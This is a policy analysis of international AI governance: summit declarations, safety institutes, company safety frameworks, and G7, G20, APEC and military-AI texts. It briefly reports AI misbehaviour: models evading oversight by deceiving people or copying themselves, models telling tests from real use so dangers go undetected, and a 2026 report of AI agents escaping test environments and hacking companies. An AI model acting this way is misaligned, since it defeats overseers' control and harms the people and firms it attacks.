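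| Seoul ministers' statement | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative | AI that helps make biological weapons or evades human oversight | Proposals on danger thresholds before Paris | China |
| Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Risks to "information integrity" | A UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue, with no date | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | Several voluntary platforms, with no dates | No leading AI power |

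### How the texts changed

The countries at Bletchley agreed to their declaration on the summit's first day, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Few sent their leader, and of the G7's national leaders, only Britain's Rishi Sunak and Italy's Giorgia Meloni came in person. The United States sent its vice-president, Kamala Harris, and China sent a vice-minister.

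*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says a catastrophe could have two causes. People might misuse the most capable AI models, or developers might fail to keep the models under control. The governments worried most about hacking and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what these models could do. In response, they made modest promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a research network and keep talking.

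At the AI Seoul Summit, the ministers were more specific than the leaders. The leaders met online on 21 May 2024 and agreed a general text, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). The next day a larger group of ministers agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which describes two kinds of severe risk. A model could give terrorists or other private groups real help in making chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. No later statement from the summit series describes the danger as precisely. China took part in the ministers' session but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Its reasons are unclear.

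In the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, the signatories thanked the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, which roughly means whether people can trust what they read and see. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, and that the United States and Britain refused.

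The two governments gave different reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned Europeans against heavy regulation. Some observers suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration, which the British government denied. Britain continued to pay for the largest government team testing AI models, so its refusal did not show a lack of interest in the dangers.

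The New Delhi summit's organisers expected to release the declaration on Friday 20 February 2026, but it came out late on Saturday, with the United States and China among its supporters, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The number of endorsers depends on the date of the count. Fortune gives 88 countries and organisations, a list on an Indian embassy's website has 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91.

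The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, counting "risks" and "risk-based", but neither "risk" nor "safety" occurs in the declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted in New Delhi. Its closest passage is a remark that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi declaration, mostly describing platforms and guidelines that the governments "take note of" or "recognize". Toronto's analysts would not count either verb as a commitment. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) also found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

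Leaders had little to do with the wording of the last two texts. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the EU's members finished endorsing the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The statement was a non-binding instrument, abbreviated "NBI" in the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). A draft of the New Delhi declaration dated 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met, appears in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It matches the final text almost word for word, apart from a few grammatical slips and an empty list of countries. The draft was labelled "revised", so an earlier version may have said more about safety.

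### The scientific report

The *International AI Safety Report* has lasted better than anything else that began at Bletchley. Governments at the summit backed a single survey of what scientists know about advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. Ministers at Seoul wrote that they looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit, and Bengio's team published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before Paris. Two short updates followed that autumn because the technology was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up.

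The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, but the writers made the final decisions on content. The report makes no policy recommendations. It covers only dangers from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. One reason for the narrower scope was to avoid duplicating the work of a new scientific panel at the United Nations.

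China nominated a member of the panel, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final text, though they had backed the first edition. The report did not need their support to go ahead, but most of the leading AI companies are American, and a shared account of the evidence is less useful if those companies' own government doesn't back it.

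It is harder to say whether the report has changed any decision. The second edition warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of its forewords, and the British government expected the New Delhi summit to showcase it. The summit's declaration, issued less than three weeks after the second edition was published, mentioned neither the report nor any of the risks it described.

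Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported on 1 July that the UN panel had also published its first findings. Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva a few days later, with participants from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Paris signatories had promised both the panel and the dialogue, and that promise was formally kept. The Paris summit deserves very little of the credit, however, because UN members had already agreed to create the two bodies in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024.

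### The safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. Most of the British one existed before the Bletchley summit, though people often describe it as a product of the summit. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million to spend. The taskforce was hiring researchers by the summer, and a week before the summit Sunak announced that it would become a permanent institute. The summit drew attention to the institute and may have sped up its creation.

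The American institute has a similar history. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported that the United States announced it at Bletchley, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October. That order had taken months to prepare. The summits probably did more to persuade later countries to open institutes. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea opened theirs that November. These countries could copy the British and American models and gain a place among the summit governments.

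The Seoul leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to build a network of these institutes. The wording was weak, but officials set up the network within six months. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Its members have since run joint tests of AI models, for instance to compare how well safeguards work in different languages. It probably helped that the institutes wanted the network and that joining required no new law and little money.

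Since then the word "safety" has been disappearing from the names.

- **February 2025:** Britain's becomes the AI Security Institute. It is to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave bias and free speech alone.
- **June 2025:** the American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department tells it to study national-security risks, assess foreign models and guard American companies against burdensome rules abroad.
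- **December 2025:** the network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Both institutes still test models for the dangers that most worried the Seoul ministers, and the British one provides staff for Bengio's report. In December 2026 the British institute was warning policymakers that methods for monitoring AI were advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety*. But an office whose instructions include protecting its own country's companies may find it harder to share bad news about them with foreign colleagues.

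The institutes can only test what companies let them see. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the public could use them.

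The US government, at least, now has much more say over model releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. These interventions go well beyond what the companies agreed to at Bletchley, but they seem to have resulted from fear of cyberattacks rather than from a summit promise.

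It also does little for other countries. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it. The Seoul leaders had hoped for cooperation based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Unless Washington shares the framework privately, British or Japanese testers can't match their methods to it.

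### The thresholds that never came

The most important summit promise was probably the one about thresholds, the points at which a model becomes too dangerous to build or release without extra protection. For example, governments might agree that no company should release a model that could guide someone with a basic science degree through making a deadly virus. With a common threshold, a company could not escape the rule by moving abroad, and governments would know when to be alarmed.

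The Seoul ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify such thresholds, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The passage includes a date, which is rare in these texts, but the rest is hedged. A government could plan to collaborate and never do so, or write proposals that nobody considered, without clearly breaking its word.

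People described the promise in stronger terms as they repeated it. According to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, nations had "signed up to developing proposals". A heading in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* said the thresholds would be decided in France. A reader who saw only that heading would have expected agreed thresholds by February 2025, but the ministers had promised at most to bring some ideas.

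The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, did ask the public for views on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. But governments brought no joint proposal to Paris, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions thresholds. On Toronto's scale this would probably earn a 0, the score for work begun but not finished.

There are several possible reasons. The American government changed three weeks before the Paris summit, the French hosts had other priorities, and researchers disagreed about how to measure whether a model would really help someone build a weapon. But the promise also had a weakness that was visible in May 2024. It did not name a person or an office to write the proposals, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 clause on risk reduction centres had at least given the job to experts.

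Meanwhile, some governments set thresholds in their own laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a 2025 California law uses 10²⁶. These figures are easy to check, but they measure the size of a training run rather than what the model can do. The EU settled on its figure before the Seoul summit, so it can't have resulted from the ministers' promise.

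### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made their own joint, voluntary commitments in Seoul, set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. The organisers had added more companies by February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the Longterm Wiki.

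Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out how it would measure severe risks, the threshold at which it would consider them intolerable and how it would stay below that threshold. A UK government press release highlighted the strongest promise, which was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies would choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Ministers had also promised to work on thresholds by the same date.

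The companies did better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit. By March 2025, nine more companies had published one, according to METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR also noted that IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents, which leaves six of the 20 companies with nothing comparable.

Scored the way Toronto scores governments, the companies get 12 marks of +1, two of 0 and six of −1. Their average is +0.30, which converts to 65%, a little below the G20's usual score.

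The three early frameworks can't count as results of the summit because they came before it. Anthropic, for example, published the first version of its own in September 2023. The other nine are the best evidence that any AI summit changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs between 3 and 10 February 2025, just before or on the day the Paris summit opened. Some of these companies would surely have written a framework eventually, because European rules were about to require something similar, but the timing suggests that the deadline made them do it sooner.

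METR checked whether the frameworks had a few basic parts, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of the model, and conditions for stopping a release. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues applied a stricter test, scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries with long experience with dangerous technology. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored only 52%.

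Outside rankings of how companies behave are also critical. In July 2026 a think tank placed Anthropic first in its twice-yearly ranking, but found that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with "existential" threats, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

Some companies have also loosened their promises or been accused of breaking them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protection. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, though the company said it was keeping them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind.

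The companies have a serious argument for weakening their promise to stop. If one company stops and its rivals continue, the world gets the dangerous model anyway, and the most careful developer loses its influence. But this was just as true in May 2024, when 16 companies promised to stop if they had to. The promise would have been most valuable when rivals continued, which is the situation the companies now give as their reason for weakening it. No summit text provided a way to make all the companies stop together, and none of the companies has publicly cancelled a model because it crossed a Seoul threshold.

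Companies may keep publishing frameworks after they drop the promises in them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions are turning some of these practices into law. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice for advanced models has similar provisions. Lawmakers found it easier to require a document that most companies already had. The California law lets each company decide how strict its framework is, so a company can comply by promising little.

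### Why safety left the agenda

The summits' official names changed along with the texts. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, Paris was the AI Action Summit and New Delhi was the AI Impact Summit. France had settled on "Action" by the Seoul meeting, before Trump was re-elected, so American pressure can't fully explain the change.

The organisers thought that the early summits had left out most of the world. Only 28 countries were at Bletchley, and few of them were poor. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the figure is probably below 10%, according to a report by Bengio and colleagues. Governments in those regions may worry less about losing control of a model than about whether their hospitals and schools can afford AI. In the report's foreword, Vaishnaw argued that for India and other developing countries, safety depends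 on inclusion and capable institutions, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential.

The organisers kept their promise on membership. The New Delhi text has about three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley one, among them Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Senegal.

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), published in a newsletter that many AI developers read, described the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

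Critics reply that the summit texts covered the hazards less as those hazards became less theoretical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Events in 2026 have strengthened the complaint. In July, five months after the New Delhi summit, it emerged that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies, as Hiscott and colleagues report. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Seoul ministers had warned in 2024 about models that evade human oversight, but the 2026 declaration contains nothing a government could cite when asking for an explanation.

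The organisers' argument is a good reason to add development to the agenda, but it doesn't explain why risk had to be removed. The Bletchley Declaration already covered both, with passages on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity alongside the sentence about catastrophic harm. At least 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries also endorsed the New Delhi text, and none has publicly withdrawn the earlier warning, so they evidently could accept language on risk.

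A more likely explanation is that the hosts wanted the summit to succeed and the United States to endorse its statement. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, so any statement it would endorse could require very little. The hosts could also point to investment as a result of the summit. Fortune described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments, which disappointed people who had hoped middle-sized powers would gain more influence over AI.

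Stronger wording would not necessarily have led to more action. The ministers' statement in Seoul described the danger best, but its promise on thresholds led to almost nothing. The later texts lack a specific task for governments or companies to carry out. Bengio's report, the network of institutes and the companies' frameworks all began with agreements that governments or companies made at Bletchley or Seoul. The closest equivalent from New Delhi is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, tests and good practice. It could be useful if the institutes fill it with serious tests, but no government has promised to use it.

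### Geneva, 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back the word "safe", at least in the host's plans.

The Swiss have put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of shaping the programme and looking for initiatives that might come out of it. She ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. CERN is a treaty organisation in which governments share expensive equipment, so she knows better than most what lasting scientific cooperation requires. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million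 Swiss francs and states that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

Early preparations have focused more on access than on danger. In December 2026, India and Switzerland discussed trustworthy infrastructure, data governance, sustainable data centres and access to computing power, according to Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026). A draft in the spring that named an office and set a date for work on severe risks would be a real change from the New Delhi summit.

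The summits also put less time pressure on governments than they did, because the gap between them has grown from about seven months to nine, then twelve and now sixteen, while new models arrive every few months. If governments agree in Geneva to report back at the following summit, they won't do so until 2028. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as that year's host.

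## AI at the G7, G20 and APEC

At the G7, the G20 and APEC, AI shares the agenda with trade, energy, wars and other events of that year, so the sherpas, who negotiate the text for their leaders, have less time to argue over it than negotiators at the AI summits do. A warning about AI can disappear from the text even if no government opposes it, because none cared enough to insist on keeping it.

These groups also have advantages. Most leaders come in person, they meet every year, and they can hand work to ministers or to organisations with permanent staff. The G7 delegated work this way in 2023 and produced what is probably the most detailed text on AI risk from any of the three groups.

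### The G7's code for companies

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and asked their ministers to work on generative AI. This work became the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the leaders published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced systems.

The code has eleven points. Under the code, developers should look for dangers before and after they release a model, publish what it can and can't do, share information about incidents, protect the model from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The dangers listed include hacking, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Seoul ministers gave a similar warning about self-copying models seven months later.

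The code contains hardly any commitments under Toronto's rules, because the leaders use it to tell companies what to do. Endorsing it did not require a government to pass a law, open an office or ask its own companies whether they were following the code.

The G7 had the OECD design a questionnaire on how AI developers manage risk. The OECD tested it with companies in 2024 and opened it to any developer in February 2025. It covers seven areas, including how a company identifies risks, how it secures its models and what it does after an incident. The OECD publishes the answers, and companies are supposed to update them every year.

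By September 2025, 20 organisations had reported, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, according to the OECD's own analysis, *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers were missing. Many of the reporting companies said they had people attack their models to find weaknesses. Tools for marking AI-made content were much less common outside the largest firms.

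The OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and companies can be as vague as they like. If a developer discovers in testing that its model can copy itself to another computer, it can accurately report that it "tests models for autonomous behaviour" and leave out the result.

The scheme still has some value. Every company answers the same questions, so outsiders can compare the answers and see what a company has dropped from one year to the next. A company that lies in a public document also takes a risk with regulators and investors. The scheme has produced published reports from named companies, which is more than most summit texts on AI have led to. It helped that the OECD had the staff to run it and that the companies already had most of the material.

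Japan has tried to take the process beyond the G7 through a Friends Group, which began with 49 countries and regions in May 2024. A government can join by supporting the aims of the process, without having to get its companies to report.

### From danger to adoption

By the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, the G7's attention had moved away from AI risk. The leaders called their text on AI a statement on prosperity, and most of it is about getting more people to use the technology. They promised to speed up its use in government, help small firms adopt it, address its demand for electricity, and give developing countries more help with access.

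The statement calls for "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI, but the only problems it discusses at any length come from wide use, such as pressure on power grids and changes to people's jobs. It has no list of dangers like the code's, which covers weapons, hacking and self-copying models.

A week before the summit, the host country's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits. The new Trump administration, which had refused to sign the Paris statement four months earlier, pushed in the same direction. Because both the host and the largest member wanted a text about growth, any government that wanted more on danger would have had to divert effort from tariffs or Ukraine.

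The G7 did not withdraw the Hiroshima code, and companies kept reporting to the OECD. A reader who looked only at the latest leaders' text would have missed the one part of the G7's work in which developers answer questions about severe risks. Checking what earlier summits started helps avoid concluding too soon that a group has lost interest.

### The American case against new bodies

The G20 has never gone as far as the Hiroshima code. In 2019 its leaders welcomed general principles drawn from the OECD's. In New Delhi in 2023 they promised an approach to AI that would favour innovation and take account of the risks. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia had to accept that wording, as did the United States and the EU.

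The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and wanted the group to leave AI governance alone. Just before technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said that Washington would urge members not to create new institutions to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, citing Reuters). Three heads of companies that such an institution might oversee were due to attend: Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in person, and Elon Musk by video.

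The American argument is partly economic. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), the administration argues that flexible, pro-innovation policies will bring growth and prosperity. A new international body could write rules that suit slower or more cautious countries, and American companies would have the most to lose because they lead the field.

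Countries also disagree about who would be in charge. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Five weeks later, at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules. Chinese officials have said it could have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Dawn (2025). China's role gives Americans who already distrust global bodies a more specific reason to distrust this one.

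Stan reports that Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety. The same government had steered the G7 towards AI adoption a year earlier, so it was not asking for a world regulator. The European Union already has its AI Act and would gain little from a G20 text that treats regulation as a mistake.

The best case for doing more came that same week from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers to the world's financial system. The chair told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to that system. Banks in different countries use the same software and owe each other money, so a regulator in one country can't deal with such an attack alone. G20 leaders created the board in 2009, during a financial crisis. If the United States had persuaded them then not to build new institutions, the board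 would not have existed to give the warning.

That does not prove that AI needs a new institution, because existing ones could do some of the work, as the board was doing, and the UN already had its scientific panel and its dialogue. The US position was also easier for other members to accept than it sounds, because no G20 member was close to getting a new AI institution through a group that works by consensus.

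Stan nevertheless thinks the wording matters, because national regulators treat agreed G20 language as a guide to what they may do, and a sentence in a communiqué is harder to undo than a speech. The first reason seems a little strong, since a European official enforcing the AI Act will look to the act and not to the G20. But where a government is still deciding whether to regulate, and its companies are lobbying against it, legislators could quote the text in parliament.

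### What the ministers agreed, and the Miami draft

The ministers at Chapel Hill did reach consensus. Their statement has six parts:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- technology for opportunity and prosperity
- training for skilled technical workers
- intellectual property policy for AI
- AI for standards and standards for AI
- industrial innovation and investment in supply chains

They also agreed on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which call on countries to pay for basic research, help bring its results to market and make it easier to adopt trusted technology, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

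None of the six headings mentions safety or risk. The one on standards could most easily cover them, since a technical standard can specify how to test a model or report a failure. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the agreement "a historic moment of unity". Agreeing to encourage innovation required little compromise from governments that all want more of it, although the G20 rarely agrees on anything easily.

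The Trump administration opposed new global bodies but still accepted some cooperation on AI risk. Three weeks after Chapel Hill, Trump agreed with Xi on the incident channel. The administration seems to object less to discussing AI's dangers than to discussing them in a large group, where other countries could outnumber it and a permanent staff might develop its own agenda.

As of 5 December the leaders have yet to meet in Miami, and nobody has published the draft declaration. AI has a small place in what people involved have said about it. Two delegates, speaking anonymously, told Patrick in the summer that the Americans wanted to remove language on poverty, gender and the shift to cleaner energy, and to focus the agenda on immigration, cross-border crime, terrorism, foreign investment and what they call fair trade. AI was not on that list, although "super intelligence" later appeared among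 the summit's themes. One of the delegates plainly resented the American approach. *Finale in Miami* (Brozus, 2026) also describes the American presidency as disruptive.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Pankin, was more positive. Карпенко reports that in November he called the draft substantial and said it was built around the main economic problems. The dispute that Базанов and Костина described on 4 December was about trade.

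Governments argue over wording that might burden them. If the AI passage has caused no dispute by the last week before the summit, it probably follows the ministers' statement closely and requires very little, so the lack of any reported disagreement is not a good sign.

A reader can therefore expect a paragraph on innovation, skills and adoption, perhaps with a phrase about trust or security. A new institution is very unlikely. It would be surprising to see a sentence about a specific danger, such as a promise to tell other members about serious AI incidents or to have the Financial Stability Board report back on AI-assisted attacks. The Financial Stability Board report is more plausible because the board already exists, its chair has raised the subject with finance ministers, and the United States would not have to accept anything new.

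All the G20 members will also have to agree on one term in Miami or avoid choosing one, because China kept "AI" in September when the White House wrote "SI". APEC's leaders had the same problem in November.

### APEC, from Gyeongju to Shenzhen

APEC has 21 members around the Pacific. It calls them economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan are among them. The United States, China, Russia and Japan all belong. APEC decides by consensus, and its texts are not binding.

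At Gyeongju in 2025, APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. In its first sentence they recognised that AI could "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide", and they then listed the benefits as innovation, productivity, competitiveness and growth. The initiative's aims include building skills and attracting investment in AI infrastructure, according to *APEC Korea 2025 Conclusion and APEC China 2026* (2025) by NCAPEC, an American business association. Trump had flown home before the meeting, so he did not hear Xi argue for a global AI organisation, but his government accepted the initiative.

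China, the host for 2026, put more about safety into the preparations. In July it held an AI forum in Chengdu, where member economies agreed on a statement with four areas of cooperation. The Chinese version, published by APEC (2026), begins with safe development and encourages a safety-first approach to AI. It also asks members to consider policies to deal with risks, and to support open-source models with strong safeguards. Members promised to hold a policy dialogue on AI within APEC's existing group on the digital economy.

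Translation makes this harder to judge. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the English announcement from APEC (2026) uses "secure". An American official may have agreed to the text thinking it meant protecting data centres from hackers, while a Chinese official agreed to the same text thinking it meant preventing accidents.

Before the Shenzhen summit, China wanted the leaders to adopt a statement that combined safe and trusted AI with its wider use in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). On 17 November, the day before the leaders met, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials, said that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI and were focused on deploying it safely and using it responsibly, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe,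 responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

The leaders' statement on technology, *Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (APEC, 2026), had a different emphasis. It covers health care, education and energy, so it probably grew out of the Chinese proposal, but everything about making AI safe is gone. The word "safety" appears once, in a phrase about safety at work, and "AI" appears only in the names of earlier APEC documents.

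The main declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook, has one sentence on the risks. In the English text, APEC (2026) encourages members to deal with data leaks, online fraud and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies" by people who mean harm. That covers a criminal who uses AI to imitate someone's voice, but not a model that escapes its developers' control, because nobody would have misused it on purpose.

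In Chinese, the same sentence in APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), as Xinhua published it, warns instead of the deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The next paragraph uses a literal Chinese equivalent of the English phrase "digital and emerging technologies" several times, so the difference can't be just the translators' usual wording. The reference to AI may be left over from an earlier draft that named AI in both languages.

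"AI" was most likely removed from the English version because the Americans prefer "super intelligence" ("SI"). If the United States would not write "AI" and China would not write "SI", a vague phrase that includes both was an easy compromise. Nobody involved has confirmed this. APEC works in English, so the version that names AI has less standing.

The leaders made APEC's working group on human resources responsible for the employment statement and asked for progress to appear in a yearly report by senior officials. They arranged no such follow-up for the sentence on misuse. In 2027, readers will be able to find a report on worker training since the Shenzhen summit, but probably nothing on the malicious use of AI.

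Singh (2026), in *Shenzhen APEC*, credited the host with getting all 21 members to adopt the summit text, and noted that China counted 50 outcomes from its year in the chair. That count measures activity more than achievement, because an outcome can be anything from a new rule to a workshop. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, found "more pomp and circumstance than substance". Most of the attention went to a meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin held alongside the summit.

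### Military AI below the level of leaders

Ministers and officials discuss AI in war at a separate series of meetings called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Like the AI summits, REAIM deals with one subject, but the governments taking part have armies that want to use the technology.

| Meeting | Text | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
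|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended; Russia had no invitation |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 countries, including the United States | China and some 30 others |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 countries present | The United States and China |

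None of the texts is legally binding. In The Hague, governments mainly agreed that military AI needed attention and that humans should remain responsible for its use. Under the more specific Seoul blueprint, governments should assess the risks of military AI, keep it from helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction, and maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, governments added practical points on clear chains of command, testing, training, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

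The AI summits' statements became vaguer and gained endorsers each time governments brought in more countries. At the REAIM summits on military AI, by contrast, the text became more practical and the number of endorsers fell by almost half between Seoul and A Coruña. The added detail may not be the only reason for that drop, because the United States had also changed presidents and its relations with Europe were poor. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Governments want limits on military AI, but each fears that a rival will ignore them and gain an advantage.

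The shorter list of endorsing countries is at least more informative. When 50 of the countries present decline to endorse a text, rivals learn something about the 35 that do. But the list is less useful for preventing an accident between great powers, because the two countries with the most advanced military AI are not on it.

REAIM has had some effect at the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the General Assembly, which passed a resolution on it in December 2024 with only Russia and North Korea voting against. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, which kept the subject under discussion but did not limit any weapon.

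A country that declines to endorse a statement may still agree with parts of it. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint in September 2024, but two months later in Lima, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, one of the blueprint's main points.

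## What Trump and Xi have agreed on AI

Trump and Xi's AI dialogue is the second the two countries have tried. Biden and Xi set up the first, which lasted one day.

### One day in Geneva, one sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Newspapers had reported that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of armed drones and the control of nuclear warheads. Instead, they agreed that their governments would talk about AI, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

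Officials took six months to arrange the talks. An American team from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese team led by the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office in January 2025.

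Under Toronto's rules, both governments would have earned full marks for the Woodside promise, because they had promised to talk and they did. Academics and former officials kept up their own contacts. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. Such meetings let people try out wording before a government has to defend it.

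When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022 and had asked China and Russia to match it, so only China's agreement was new.

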